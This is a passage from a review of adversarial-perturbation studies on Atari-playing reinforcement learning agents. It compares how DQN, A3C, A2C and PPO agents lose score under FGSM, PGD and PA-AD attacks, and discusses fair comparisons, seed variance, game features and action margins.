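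All four agents had practically stopped playing by that point, so the result can't show which would fail first as the budget grows. Tests at smaller budgets are more useful for that. Many come from papers that propose defences, because these papers use an ordinary agent as a baseline.

### Ten-step PGD against DQN

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained DQN agents to play Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner. They attacked the agents with ten steps of PGD at ε = 1/255, or one grey level, and averaged the returns over 50 episodes.

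The Pong agent's score fell from 21.0 to −21.0, the lowest possible. The Freeway agent's score fell from 34.0 to 0, and the BankHeist agent's from 1,308 to 56. In a later test of the same agent, the RoadRunner score fell from 43,390 to 0.

The attack used the same loss as the four-game study. Each step moved an input by a tenth of ε, so an input changed by the full grey level only if all ten steps pushed it the same way. These agents also received a single frame instead of the usual stack of four, which cuts the linear model's predicted effect to a quarter. The DQN agents still lost nearly all of their score.

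Zhang and colleagues trained the agents for 6 million frames, compared with the 20 million they say is usual in DQN papers. The short training might have made the agents more fragile, although the Pong agent had a perfect score when it wasn't attacked. Attacking half the frames during training, as Behzadan and Munir had tried, didn't help. Agents trained that way scored −21.0 in Pong, 0 in Freeway, 9 in BankHeist and 14 in RoadRunner under the same PGD attack.

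By contrast, a DQN agent scored 44,732 in RoadRunner under this attack after Zhang and colleagues trained it with a penalty whenever a perturbation could change its preferred action. However, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found that undefended agents coped better than defended ones when the screen's brightness, contrast or rotation changed.

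### An A3C agent that withstood the same attack

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested undefended DQN and A3C agents at three budgets, again with ten steps of PGD. The table gives average returns over 20 episodes. Freeway has no A3C row because A3C failed to learn the game.

| Game | Agent | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 5/255 |
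|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 |
| Pong | A3C | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −17.9 |
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| BankHeist | A3C | 1,109 | 1,103 | 535 | 115 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | A3C | 34,420 | 31,040 | 3,025 | 350 |
| Freeway | DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At an attack budget of one grey level, the A3C agents kept at least 90% of their clean returns, while the DQN agents kept almost none. At five grey levels, the A3C agents also failed, so the gap between the two depends heavily on the budget.

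The gap may come from differences in network design and training length rather than from the training algorithm. The A3C network had four convolutional layers, each followed by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, while the DQN network had three and no pooling. The A3C agents also trained for 20 million steps and the DQN agents for 6 million. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that pooling made the A3C agents less sensitive to many small changes. They did remove one other difference, random action choice, by having the A3C agents always take their most probable action in these tests.

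The A3C result in Pong also differs greatly from the results of other studies. Oikarinen and colleagues' A3C agent still had a perfect score at 3/255, or about 0.012. The A2C agent that Qiaoben and colleagues trained lost every point at 0.008, and another A2C agent, described below, fell to −13 at 0.0005. That last agent received four frames, so its attacker could alter four times as many inputs. Even allowing for that, and assuming equal average gradients, the linear model predicts that the attack on the A3C agent would have about six times the effect of the attack at 0.0005.

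Either the agent was unusually sturdy or ten-step PGD was a poor attack on it. Oikarinen and colleagues tried to estimate the worst case with a method called *greedy worst-case reward*. At each decision, it:

1. calculates the range within which each of the network's outputs could fall under any perturbation allowed by the budget;
2. lists every action that could come out on top, given those ranges;
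3. makes the agent take the one it likes least.

At ε = 1/255, the A3C agents scored −21.0 in Pong, 0.5 in BankHeist and 0 in RoadRunner by this measure, no better than DQN. These scores don't show that A3C was equally fragile, because the calculated ranges can be much wider than any real perturbation could achieve, especially for a network without robust training. If the ranges are so wide that every action seems possible, the method makes the agent always take its lowest-ranked action, which would ruin any agent's score. The true worst case for these A3C agents lies between the PGD scores and these very low ones.

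Other results also suggest that PGD with this loss isn't a demanding test. Oikarinen and colleagues noticed that some defended agents scored slightly higher under attack than without it, which can happen when an attack changes actions without regard to the score. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used PGD at 1/255 as a baseline against PPO in Pong and reports that its own attack did more damage.

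### An attacker that plans ahead

Suppose an agent reaches a fork. The right-hand path is worth 5 points, and the left-hand path leads to a second fork, where one choice is worth 10 points and the other nothing. The agent plans to go left and collect 10. An FGSM attacker pushes it away from its preferred action at the first fork, so it goes right and gets 5. An attacker that waits until the second fork can leave the agent with nothing.

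In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021; not the team behind the critical point attack) used a small problem of this kind to prove that an attacker who optimises FGSM's objective perfectly can still miss the most damaging attack. Their alternative, PA-AD, has two parts. The *director* is a reinforcement learning agent that receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed, and so learns which mistakes will most reduce the victim's long-run reward. The *actor* then uses a single gradient step, as FGSM does, to compute a perturbation that makes the victim commit the chosen mistake.

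This division makes the attack much easier to learn. Against a DQN agent in an Atari game, the director picks from at most 18 actions. SA-RL, a rival method, has to learn how much to change each input, and it never became a good attacker in these games with the same amount of training.

The procedure differs for A2C because an A2C agent samples its action. The director chooses a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor pushes them as far that way as the budget allows. In theory, the best possible director gives the strongest possible attack on either kind of agent, but the A2C version uses an approximation that loses this guarantee. The A2C scores may therefore be further from the true worst case than the DQN scores, though the A2C directors trained for longer (10 million frames, against 5 million for DQN).

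### DQN and A2C as the attack gets stronger

Sun and colleagues trained their own DQN and A2C agents with the usual four-frame input and averaged each return over 1,000 episodes, far more than the other studies used. Five games appear in both sets of results. In Alien and Tutankham, two games that are new here, the agent explores a maze while creatures chase it.

The table includes three attacks besides PA-AD. The momentum attack is a ten-step version of FGSM, similar to the one that Inkawhich and colleagues tried in transfer attacks. MaxDiff, which also takes ten steps, is designed to change the action probabilities as much as possible, regardless of which actions become more likely.

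| Game | Agent | ε | Clean | FGSM | Momentum | MaxDiff | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | −14 | 15 | −21 |
| Pong | A2C | 0.0005 | 20 | −4 | −11 | 18 | −13 |
| Alien | DQN | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 775 | 869 | 256 |
| Alien | A2C | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,062 | 940 | 1,482 | 507 |
| Tutankham | DQN | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 26 | 130 | 0 |
| Tutankham | A2C | 0.001 | 258 | 139 | 134 | 196 | 71 |
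| RoadRunner | DQN | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 36,074 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | A2C | 0.002 | 34,367 | 9,198 | 5,410 | 31,856 | 2,773 |
| Seaquest | DQN | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 5,718 | 2,304 |
| Seaquest | A2C | 0.005 | 1,752 | 356 | 179 | 46 | 4 |

PA-AD made the DQN agent lose every point in Pong with a budget of ε = 0.0002, which is a twentieth of one grey level.

The A2C agent faced a larger budget in every game, so the scores can't be compared directly. But a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so if A2C still keeps more of its score, the difference in budgets can't be the reason.

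A2C kept more of its return than DQN in Pong, Alien and Tutankham under all four attacks. In Pong, FGSM left a normalised return of 0.25 for DQN and 0.41 for A2C. PA-AD, a stronger attack, reduced DQN to about zero and A2C to 0.18, so the gap stayed about the same. In Alien, FGSM left DQN with 50% of its clean return and A2C with 66%, and PA-AD left them with 16% and 31%. The gap narrowed substantially only in Tutankham, from 41 percentage points to 28, because DQN had only 13% of its clean return left after FGSM and could not fall much further.

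In RoadRunner, the stronger attack, PA-AD, reversed the order of DQN and A2C. Under FGSM, DQN kept 37% of its clean return and A2C kept 27%, though A2C faced four times the attack budget. Under PA-AD, DQN scored nothing, while A2C kept 8%, again with four times the budget. A2C also did better under MaxDiff, keeping 93% to DQN's 78%. DQN's apparent advantage under FGSM therefore came at least partly from FGSM's poorer choice of targets.

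Seaquest is the only game where DQN kept a larger share of its clean return than A2C under every attack. PA-AD left DQN with 22% and A2C with almost nothing. However, the A2C agent faced ten times the attack budget in this game, so the result doesn't show which agent is more robust. The DQN agent's clean return was also six times as high as A2C's.

The same experiment helps separate the effect of extra gradient steps from that of a better objective. Going from one step to ten with momentum lowered all ten scores in the table, but often only slightly; the A2C score in Tutankham, for example, fell from 139 to 134. PA-AD used a single step and still gave the lowest score in every row, usually by a wide margin. For undefended agents at these budgets, the choice of which mistake to induce mattered more than extra gradient steps.

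Pattanaik and colleagues had proposed always pushing the agent toward the worst immediate action. When Sun and colleagues tried this against DQN, it did less damage than FGSM in six of seven games. In Pong, the agent still scored 14, compared with −10 under FGSM. The exception was RoadRunner, where the score fell to 5,765. The attack is probably weaker in most games because the worst action tends to have the widest margin to overcome, and such a small perturbation budget often isn't enough.

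With a larger perturbation budget, an attacker can make the agent take almost any action. Sun and colleagues picked random target actions for a DQN agent in Pong and ran 100 steps of PGD at ε = 0.005. The agent took the target action every time, whereas the same attack on an image classifier with a similar network produced the target label only 15% of the time. An attacker with this much control effectively plays the game, so the final score depends on the actions it chooses.

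Random noise doesn't explain these losses. Sun and colleagues ran the random-sign control that Kos and Song's experiment lacked, and scores barely changed except in Seaquest, where the DQN agent's score fell from 10,650 to 8,177. With 1,000 episodes behind each average, that drop is too large to be chance, so this agent was somewhat sensitive even to random noise.

But learned attacks aren't always stronger. In the Breakout results from He and colleagues, PA-AD left all four agents with more points than FGSM did. Sun and colleagues found the opposite for A2C in the same game, where FGSM at ε = 0.0005 lowered the score from 356 to 86 and PA-AD lowered it to 44. The two tests measured the budget under different norms. The strength of a learned attack also depends on how well its director was trained, so a high score under PA-AD could mean either that the agent is robust or that the attacker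 learned badly.

### BankHeist at the same budget

Sun and colleagues also attacked an undefended A2C agent in BankHeist at ε = 1/255 and 3/255, so it can be compared at an equal ε with the DQN agent that Zhang and colleagues trained for the game.

| Agent | Attack | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (Zhang and colleagues) | Ten-step PGD | 1,308 | 56 | not tested |
| A2C (Sun and colleagues) | FGSM's objective | 1,228 | 972 | 697 |
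| A2C (Sun and colleagues) | MaxDiff | 1,228 | 1,095 | 913 |
| A2C (Sun and colleagues) | PA-AD | 1,228 | 436 | 284 |

Under attacks of one grey level, the DQN agent kept 4% of its clean return. The A2C agent kept 79% when the attacker only pushed it away from its preferred action, but 36% under PA-AD, so the weaker attack made it look more than twice as robust as PA-AD did. A2C's 36% is still 32 percentage points above DQN's 4%. The gap could be slightly larger, because nobody ran PA-AD against this DQN agent, and doing so could have lowered its score a little further.

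The agents came from different groups and differed in more than their algorithm. The A2C agent received four frames and could choose from all the game's actions, while the DQN agent received one frame and had only six actions. The extra frames should have made the A2C agent easier to attack, so they can't explain its better score. Sampling might explain it, because the A2C agent samples its actions and can still choose a good one after an attacker lowers its probability.

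### The same DQN agents in two papers

Zhang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues both report DQN scores that collapse under perturbations of 1/255 in four games. These results are not independent, because Oikarinen and colleagues attacked the undefended DQN agents that Zhang and colleagues had released. The results therefore don't show how agents from another training run would score.

The second test works as a check on the measurements, and its results mostly agree with them. The exception is BankHeist, where Zhang and colleagues measured a score of 56 under attack and Oikarinen and colleagues measured 30. Variation between episodes is too small to explain the difference, so the attack or the test probably differed in some detail. The conclusion doesn't change, because both scores are close to zero.

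When Zhang and colleagues tested PPO on simulated robots, they trained at least 15 agents for each task because performance varied so much between training runs. They report no such spread for their Atari agents, which each took about 15 hours to train.

Other agents support the finding about DQN. Sun and colleagues trained their own DQN agents, which failed in Pong and RoadRunner at much smaller budgets. In Freeway, FGSM at ε = 0.0003 lowered their DQN agent's score from 34 to 12. Tekgul and colleagues' DQN agents in Pong and Freeway also collapsed, at ε = 0.01. The finding that A3C agents withstood one grey level has no comparable support, because Oikarinen and colleagues trained those agents and no other study here tested them.

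Sun and colleagues tested defended agents supplied by Oikarinen and colleagues, and the results are a reason to be cautious about ten-step PGD. Oikarinen and colleagues reported a score of 39,560 for their defended DQN agent in RoadRunner at 3/255. Sun and colleagues used the same loss but took 30 steps, each a tenth of ε, which is enough to move an input to one edge of its allowed range and then across to the other. The agent scored 9,808 under this attack and 1,366 under PA-AD. The two papers report different clean scores, 44,495 and 39,102, so they may have tested different versions of the agent. But if extra steps can lower a defended agent's score this much, the undefended A3C agent's perfect score in Pong at the same budget might not hold under a longer attack, and neither paper reports a longer attack on that agent.

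## Which algorithms and games were most fragile across the studies

Most experiments that attacked DQN alongside A3C or A2C found DQN more fragile. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the comparisons were fair. For a comparison to be fair, the attacker must have had the same budget against both agents, or a larger one against the agent that lost less. At least one agent must also have kept some of its skill, because if both lost all of it, the results can't show which was more robust.

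The table lists the experiments that attacked two or more algorithms in the same game. It gives budgets in grey levels, each 1/255 of the range from black to white. The last column names the algorithm that lost more and is empty where the results don't allow a fair comparison. The table omits Zhang and colleagues' study and *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* because each attacked only one algorithm in Atari games.

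| Study | Games | Agents | Attack | Budget (grey levels) | Lost more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders | DQN, A3C, TRPO | FGSM | Several, including 0.26 | DQN |
| Huang and colleagues | Chopper Command | DQN, A3C, TRPO | FGSM | Several, including 0.26 | |
| Lin et al. | Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest, Qbert, Chopper Command | DQN, A3C | Timed Carlini–Wagner | Below 1.8 | DQN |
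| Lin et al. | Pong | DQN, A3C | Timed Carlini–Wagner | Below 1.8 | A3C, or a tie |
| Qu and colleagues | Six games | DQN, PPO, A2C, ACKTR | One to ten pixels | No limit per pixel | |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | Pong, BankHeist, RoadRunner | DQN, A3C | Ten-step PGD | 1 | DQN |
| Tekgul and colleagues | Freeway | DQN, A2C, PPO | Five attacks, including FGSM | 2.6 | DQN and A2C |
| Tekgul and colleagues | Pong, Breakout | DQN, A2C, PPO | Five attacks, including FGSM | 2.6 | |
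| Qiaoben and colleagues | Pong, Qbert, Space Invaders, BeamRider | DQN, A2C | One gradient step | 1.0 to 3.6 | |
| Sun and colleagues | Pong, Alien, Tutankham | DQN, A2C | FGSM | DQN 0.05 to 0.19, A2C 0.13 to 0.26 | DQN |
| Sun and colleagues | RoadRunner | DQN, A2C | PA-AD | DQN 0.13, A2C 0.51 | DQN |
| Sun and colleagues | Seaquest | DQN, A2C | FGSM, PA-AD | DQN 0.13, A2C 1.3 | |
| *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* | Qbert, Space Invaders | A2C, PPO | FGSM | Largest tested | PPO |
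| He and colleagues | Pong, Breakout | DQN, A3C, TRPO (PPO in Breakout) | FGSM | About 2.3 | |

Most of the empty cells are for tests where the attack budget was so large that every agent failed. Qu and colleagues altered a different number of frames for each algorithm, and Sun and colleagues gave the attacker ten times the budget against A2C in Seaquest. Lin et al. compared raw scores and named only Pong as an exception, so their entries are less certain than the others.

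### How often DQN came out worst

DQN lost more performance than A3C or A2C in 14 of the table's 15 comparisons between them. The exception is Pong in the timed attack by Lin et al., although three other studies found DQN more vulnerable in that game.

*The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), a survey of security problems in reinforcement learning, describes Lin et al.'s timed attack as confirming Huang et al.'s earlier finding that DQN is the more vulnerable algorithm. Both studies did find DQN more vulnerable overall, but of the three games they share, they clearly agree only on Seaquest. They disagree on Pong, and only Lin et al. found DQN more vulnerable in Chopper Command.

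Chance alone could produce such a record. If DQN and A3C were equally fragile, each would have a 50% chance of losing more in any given game. DQN would then do worse in all four of four games 1 time in 16, and in at least four of five games about 19% of the time (6 of the 32 possible outcomes).

DQN was the most fragile algorithm in four of five games in Lin et al., three of four in Huang et al., and all three in Oikarinen et al. At least three out of four would happen by chance 31% of the time, and three out of three would happen one time in eight. No single study's count of games is convincing on its own.

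Pooling the games makes the evidence against DQN look much stronger, but the games aren't independent. If the results were 15 independent coin tosses, at least 14 would go against DQN only about once in 2,000 tries. Within a study, however, the agents for different games usually share training code, network design and training length. If any of these made DQN fragile in one game, it probably did so in the others too.

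A more cautious count treats each study as one coin toss. Four studies compare DQN with A3C or A2C, and all four lean towards DQN being more fragile. If neither side were more fragile, the chance of that would be 1 in 16, or 1 in 8 if we also count the chance of all four leaning the other way. The true strength of the evidence lies between 1 in 8 and 1 in 2,000, probably much nearer 1 in 8.

The requirement for a fair comparison also biases the count against DQN. Sun and colleagues always gave the attacker a larger budget against A2C. If DQN lost more anyway, the result counts against DQN, but if A2C lost more, the larger budget might be the reason, so the cell stays empty. Their experiment could therefore never add a result in DQN's favour. If the undecided games are included, DQN did worse in three of five games under FGSM, which could easily happen by chance. However, that count understates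 the evidence against DQN, because it did worse in those three games despite facing the weaker attacker.

The size of the gaps matters as well as the number of games. Oikarinen and colleagues found a gap between DQN and A3C at one grey level that is far too wide for luck in the test episodes to explain. But their DQN and A3C agents also had different network designs, so this result, the most dramatic one, is among the hardest to attribute to the algorithm.

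He and colleagues also tested DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO agents in Pong with either of two defences, and the agents didn't all end up at the bottom of the scale. With the defence called MF, the DQN agent scored 2.97 under AAT, the team's own attack, and the A3C agent scored 3.54, a difference of about half a point on a scale from −21 to 21. The defence may have protected one agent more than the other, so these scores don't show how undefended agents compare, but they give no support for a large gap.

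There is much less evidence on TRPO and PPO. TRPO did better than DQN in three games in one study, but in the only later test of undefended TRPO agents, every agent scored near the minimum. The only fair comparison between PPO and DQN was in Freeway, and it included a single PPO agent. PPO did worse than A2C under constant FGSM attacks in Qbert and Space Invaders, but significantly better in Pong when the attacks came only at random moments.

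Oikarinen and colleagues also attacked undefended PPO agents in three games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. On the levels used in training, these agents kept 76% to 85% of their clean returns under perturbations of one grey level and 29% to 40% under perturbations of five. These results resemble the A3C results in Atari more than the DQN results, but the ProcGen agents used a much larger network, and nobody attacked a DQN agent in the same games.

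Undefended DQN agents have usually been more fragile than A3C or A2C agents at small perturbation budgets, but the evidence doesn't support ranking A3C, TRPO and PPO against one another.

### A few trained agents can give the wrong ranking

Counting games also hides how few agents each result is based on. Two agents trained with the same algorithm and settings can turn out very differently if their random seeds differ. The seed fixes the random numbers used in training, including the network's initial weights. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes an experiment from *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), in which Henderson and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups could look as if they came from different algorithms.

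TRPO's results also vary between runs. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) compared averages of five TRPO runs on simulated robots and found that two averages can differ. It also notes that some public code includes tools for finding the best seed, and selecting that seed makes an algorithm look better than it does in a typical run.

Those experiments used robots, but Atari agents vary as well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues trained each algorithm 100 times on Atari 100k, a test of how well agents learn 26 games from little play. They then checked how much the results would have changed with fewer runs. For SPR, the median from five runs differed from the median from 100 runs by about 36% of SPR's average improvement over a rival algorithm. They estimate that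 reliable medians on this benchmark need 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers often consider enough.

A single unusual agent can account for much of the variation. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the widest spread in best scores came from one network that scored over 200, though random sampling of the training data had appeared to cause it.

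These studies measured clean returns. The attack studies in the table don't report how much attacked returns vary between training runs, so we don't know how large the problem is. Suppose that the normalised attacked returns of agents trained with each algorithm are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, a figure invented for illustration. In Pong, Sun and colleagues found a gap of 0.16 between DQN and A2C under FGSM. If the two algorithms were equally fragile and faced the same attack budget, comparing one agent of each would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. Comparing the averages of ten agents of each would produce one about 7% of the time.

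Running more test episodes reveals little about what another training run would have produced, even with the 1,000 episodes behind each of Sun and colleagues' averages. *Let's Play Again* (2019) makes a related distinction between the variability of a training algorithm and that of one trained agent, and warns that choosing which seeds to report can bias results.

Huang and colleagues kept at most three agents for each algorithm in a game, and Tekgul and colleagues trained one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still warns readers against treating one lucky seed as evidence. Researchers have taken more care with simulated robots, which have far fewer inputs. Sun and colleagues trained 21 defended PPO agents on these robots with the same settings and reported the one with median robustness. Doing the same with undefended Atari agents would show whether the advantage of A3C and A2C over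 DQN is larger than the differences between runs.

Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers picked Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner because Q-learning agents such as DQN learn them easily. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) still tested DQN agents in the same four games, partly with agents that earlier teams had released. More papers on these games therefore don't necessarily provide more independent evidence, or evidence about Atari games in general.

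### The order of the games changes with the agent and the budget

Comparing games requires the same kind of agent, attack and budget in each, and a measure such as normalised return that removes differences in scoring. In *PGN* (2023), which proposes an attack that generates its perturbations with a network, the PGD baseline lowered an agent's score from 719 to 179 in Space Invaders and from 5,460 to 35 in Qbert. The Space Invaders agent kept a quarter of its score and the Qbert agent almost none, but 179 is exactly the random-play score that the TRPO paper gives for Space Invaders, so neither agent had any measurable skill left.

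The perturbations in *PGN* were probably also too large to show which game fails first. *PGN* reports peak signal-to-noise ratios (a standard measure of image distortion) of 6 to 18 decibels for FGSM, which by the usual formula means a typical change of at least 32 grey levels.

The next table uses smaller budgets and compares games only within one study. For Pong and Seaquest, the normalised returns use the random-play scores given earlier. For the other games, the table gives the attacked return divided by the clean return, rounded to two decimals. These ratios are marked "≤" because the normalised return can't be higher than the ratio if random play scores zero or more. In BankHeist, the agent robs banks while police cars chase it, and in RoadRunner it controls a bird running from a coyote.

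| Agent and attack | Budget (grey levels) | Normalised return, lowest first |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, FGSM (Sun and colleagues) | 0.13 | Seaquest 0.35, RoadRunner ≤ 0.37 |
| DQN, FGSM (Sun and colleagues) | 0.19 | Tutankham ≤ 0.13, Alien ≤ 0.50 |
| A2C, FGSM (Sun and colleagues) | 0.13 | Breakout ≤ 0.24, Pong 0.41 |
| A2C, FGSM (Sun and colleagues) | 0.26 | Tutankham ≤ 0.54, Alien ≤ 0.66 |
| DQN, PGD (Oikarinen and colleagues) | 1 | Pong −0.01, Freeway ≤ 0, RoadRunner ≤ 0, BankHeist ≤ 0.02 |
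| A3C, PGD (Oikarinen and colleagues) | 3 | RoadRunner ≤ 0.09, BankHeist ≤ 0.48, Pong 1.00 |
| A3C, PGD (Oikarinen and colleagues) | 5 | RoadRunner ≤ 0.01, Pong 0.06, BankHeist ≤ 0.10 |

Tutankham appears more fragile than Alien for both DQN and A2C under FGSM. For A2C, this order would reverse only if random play scored more than about 400 points in Alien. Under PA-AD, the A2C figures are at most about 0.28 for Tutankham and 0.31 for Alien, too close to tell which game is more fragile without subtracting the random-play scores.

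Pong's fragility ranking varies across the studies. It was among the most fragile games for the DQN agents that Sun and colleagues trained, where a budget of 0.05 grey levels cut the normalised return to 0.25. The agents in the other six games faced larger budgets, but only the Tutankham agent lost a larger share of its score. The Boxing agent kept 53 of its 96 points at five times the Pong budget.

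With an attack budget of three grey levels, the A3C agents had a perfect score in Pong, which was the most robust of the three games. With a budget of five, Pong was less robust than BankHeist. The ranking of games can therefore change with the attack budget, even when the agents and attack method are the same.

Outside Atari, the same algorithm can also look robust or fragile depending on the task. On *RoAd-RL*'s scale, where 1 means no loss, DQN scored 0.969 under FGSM in the highway-driving task and 0.793 in LunarLander.

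The evidence for a ranking of games is weaker than the evidence that DQN is more fragile than A3C or A2C. A few pairs of games have a consistent order within one study, but no game has been the most fragile across algorithms, attacks and budgets. Each game also has a separately trained agent, so a difference between Pong and Alien might come from the games or from the particular agents trained on them.

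### What might make a game fragile

Four features of games could explain why some scores collapse sooner than others. The effect of score limits is visible in the published results. The evidence about how much a wrong action hurts the score comes mostly from within single games, and the roles of small objects and interchangeable actions are still conjecture.

Once an agent reaches a game's lowest possible score, a stronger attack can't reduce it further. The minimum is −21 in Pong, where random play already scores −20.4, and 0 in Freeway, where the agent guides a chicken across a busy road. The undefended DQN agent of Tekgul and colleagues scored −21.0 in Pong under FGSM perturbations of 2.6 grey levels and −20.5 under perturbations of about 13. In Freeway, it scored 0 at both perturbation sizes.

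Normalised return can fall further below random play in Space Invaders than in Pong. Under the attack by Qiaoben and colleagues, the DQN agent's Space Invaders score of 80 corresponds to a normalised return of about −0.30, whereas a near-perfect Pong agent can fall no lower than about −0.01. An attack that makes a Pong agent worse than random therefore barely shows in its normalised return.

Pong scores also have a ceiling. An agent that usually wins every point with time to spare could make many more bad moves before its score changed, so A3C's perfect score at three grey levels might hide such errors. These limits affect how well a score measures damage, but they don't show whether the agent's decisions are easier or harder to change.

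Lin et al. demonstrated in Pong that the harm from one wrong action depends on when the agent takes it. When they perturbed the input at step 84, as the ball was about to reach the paddle, the agent moved down instead of up and missed. A perturbation at step 25, with the ball far away, had no effect on the reward. They also found that attacking a quarter of the steps did as much harm on average as attacking all of them, which suggests that the harm from a wrong action varies between steps in other games as well.

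The studies here haven't directly tested whether this explains differences between games. A missed ball seems to matter more in Breakout than in Pong because the agent loses one of its five lives, and losing all five ends the episode. A Pong agent can miss a ball and still win the next 20 points. The A2C results fit this idea, since performance fell more in Breakout than in Pong at the same budget, but they cover only one pair of games and one agent type.

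This explanation doesn't fully account for Freeway, where a single wrong move usually loses only a little time. Tekgul and colleagues found that attacks changed fewer actions in Freeway than in their other games, yet their DQN agent's score still fell from 34 to between 0 and 4 under all five attacks at 2.6 grey levels. Small delays can evidently add up to failure when the attack never stops.

Some games may be more fragile because mistakes do more damage in them. Researchers could test this without adversarial images by replacing the same share of an agent's actions with wrong ones in every game and measuring how much worse it plays. If the games where performance fell most were also the ones where agents failed soonest under FGSM, the damage done by mistakes would be a good explanation. If not, the difference between games would more likely come from how easily the attacker can change the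 agent's decisions.

In Pong and Breakout, the correct action depends on a ball that covers very few pixels, which may make these games easier to attack. The fake ball that Huang and colleagues' ℓ1 attack created in one game is consistent with this idea, but they didn't vary the size of the ball or compare games with small and large objects.

The argument is also weaker for ordinary FGSM, which changes the whole screen slightly and can't produce a convincing ball with a budget below one grey level. RoadRunner is a partial counterexample, since its bird and coyote are much larger than a Pong ball, yet it was the most fragile of the three games for A3C at both three and five grey levels. A proper test would be to enlarge the ball in Pong, train new agents on the modified game and attack them at the same budgets.

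Some of Pong's six actions are duplicates, so an attack that only switches the agent between them does no harm. FGSM may often cause such switches, because the agent's second most likely action could easily be a duplicate of its first. We would then expect games with many duplicate actions to appear more robust under FGSM than under an attack that targets harmful actions.

The defence that Oikarinen and colleagues designed takes this into account. During training, it penalises an agent if a perturbation could make it switch to a much worse action, but hardly at all if the two actions have similar Q-values, because switching between equally good actions isn't a problem. They didn't measure how often attacks on undefended agents cause such harmless switches.

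The Pong results of Sun and colleagues are consistent with the idea. MaxDiff, which ignores which actions become likelier, hurt the DQN agent much less than FGSM or PA-AD did. But PA-AD also beat MaxDiff in their other games, and an attacker that plans ahead has advantages unrelated to duplicate actions. A cleaner experiment would train agents on Pong with three actions and with six, then compare how much FGSM and PA-AD harm each group.

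## Why value-based and policy-gradient agents might differ

In most fair comparisons, DQN was more fragile than A3C or A2C at small perturbation budgets, but Huang and colleagues, who first reported the difference, did not explain it. How much an agent loses under attack depends on how small a perturbation can change its action and how much the wrong action lowers its score.

The consequences of wrong actions can make an agent fragile even if it has no neural network. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes an agent that learned to cross a grid without a neural network. An attacker who shifts its observed position by one square can keep it from reaching its goal. Most explanations for DQN's fragility instead concern the size of the perturbation, which a short calculation can estimate.

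### The smallest perturbation that changes an action

Let m be the action margin between the preferred action a* and a rival b, so that m = z(a*) − z(b), where z is the network's output before any softmax. If a perturbation η is small enough for the network to behave like a linear model, the margin becomes

m(x + η) ≈ m(x) + Σ gᵢηᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the margin with respect to input i. The attacker wants to bring the margin down to zero. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the best choice is to move every input by ε against the sign of its gradient, which takes ε|gᵢ| off the margin for each input. The total reduction is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, written ‖∇m‖₁ and called the ℓ1 norm. The action therefore flips at

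ε = m / ‖∇m‖₁

This ratio is the agent's flip budget for that screen. If there are several rival actions, the budget is the smallest of their ratios. DeepFool, which Tekgul and colleagues used to build their universal patterns, uses the ℓ2 version of the ratio.

In a hypothetical example, a DQN agent has a margin of 0.2 and a gradient norm of 100, so a perturbation of 0.002, or half a grey level, flips its action. A policy-gradient agent has a margin of 3 and a gradient norm of 500, so flipping its action takes a perturbation of 0.006, or one and a half grey levels. The DQN agent fails at a third of the budget, apparently because of its small margin.

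But if we multiply all the DQN agent's outputs by 15, its margin rises to 3 and its gradient norm to 1,500, so its action still flips at 0.002. Dividing the other agent's outputs by 15 likewise leaves its flip budget at 0.006. A small gap between Q-values therefore makes an agent fragile only if the gradient isn't correspondingly small.

The formula is an estimate, because real networks aren't linear. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter measure, the action certification rate, which is the share of decisions proven to stay the same under every perturbation within the budget. With a budget of one grey level, their best defended DQN agents reached 100% in Pong and Freeway but just over 47% in RoadRunner. A decision that fails this test isn't necessarily vulnerable, because the proof uses cautious bounds. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*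 (2020) applies worst-case bounds to both Q-values and policy outputs, so researchers could measure both kinds of agent in the same way. The studies that compare DQN with A3C or A2C report scores but not how large a perturbation must be to change a decision.

### Small gaps between Q-values

Sun and colleagues proposed an explanation based on the training losses. An image classifier's cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the correct label's output rises further above the others. DQN training only shrinks the difference between each Q-value and its target, so it doesn't push the actions' values further apart once they are accurate. They conclude that a smaller perturbation is enough to change a DQN agent's choice than a classifier's, assuming that the outputs of both networks change at similar rates as the image changes.

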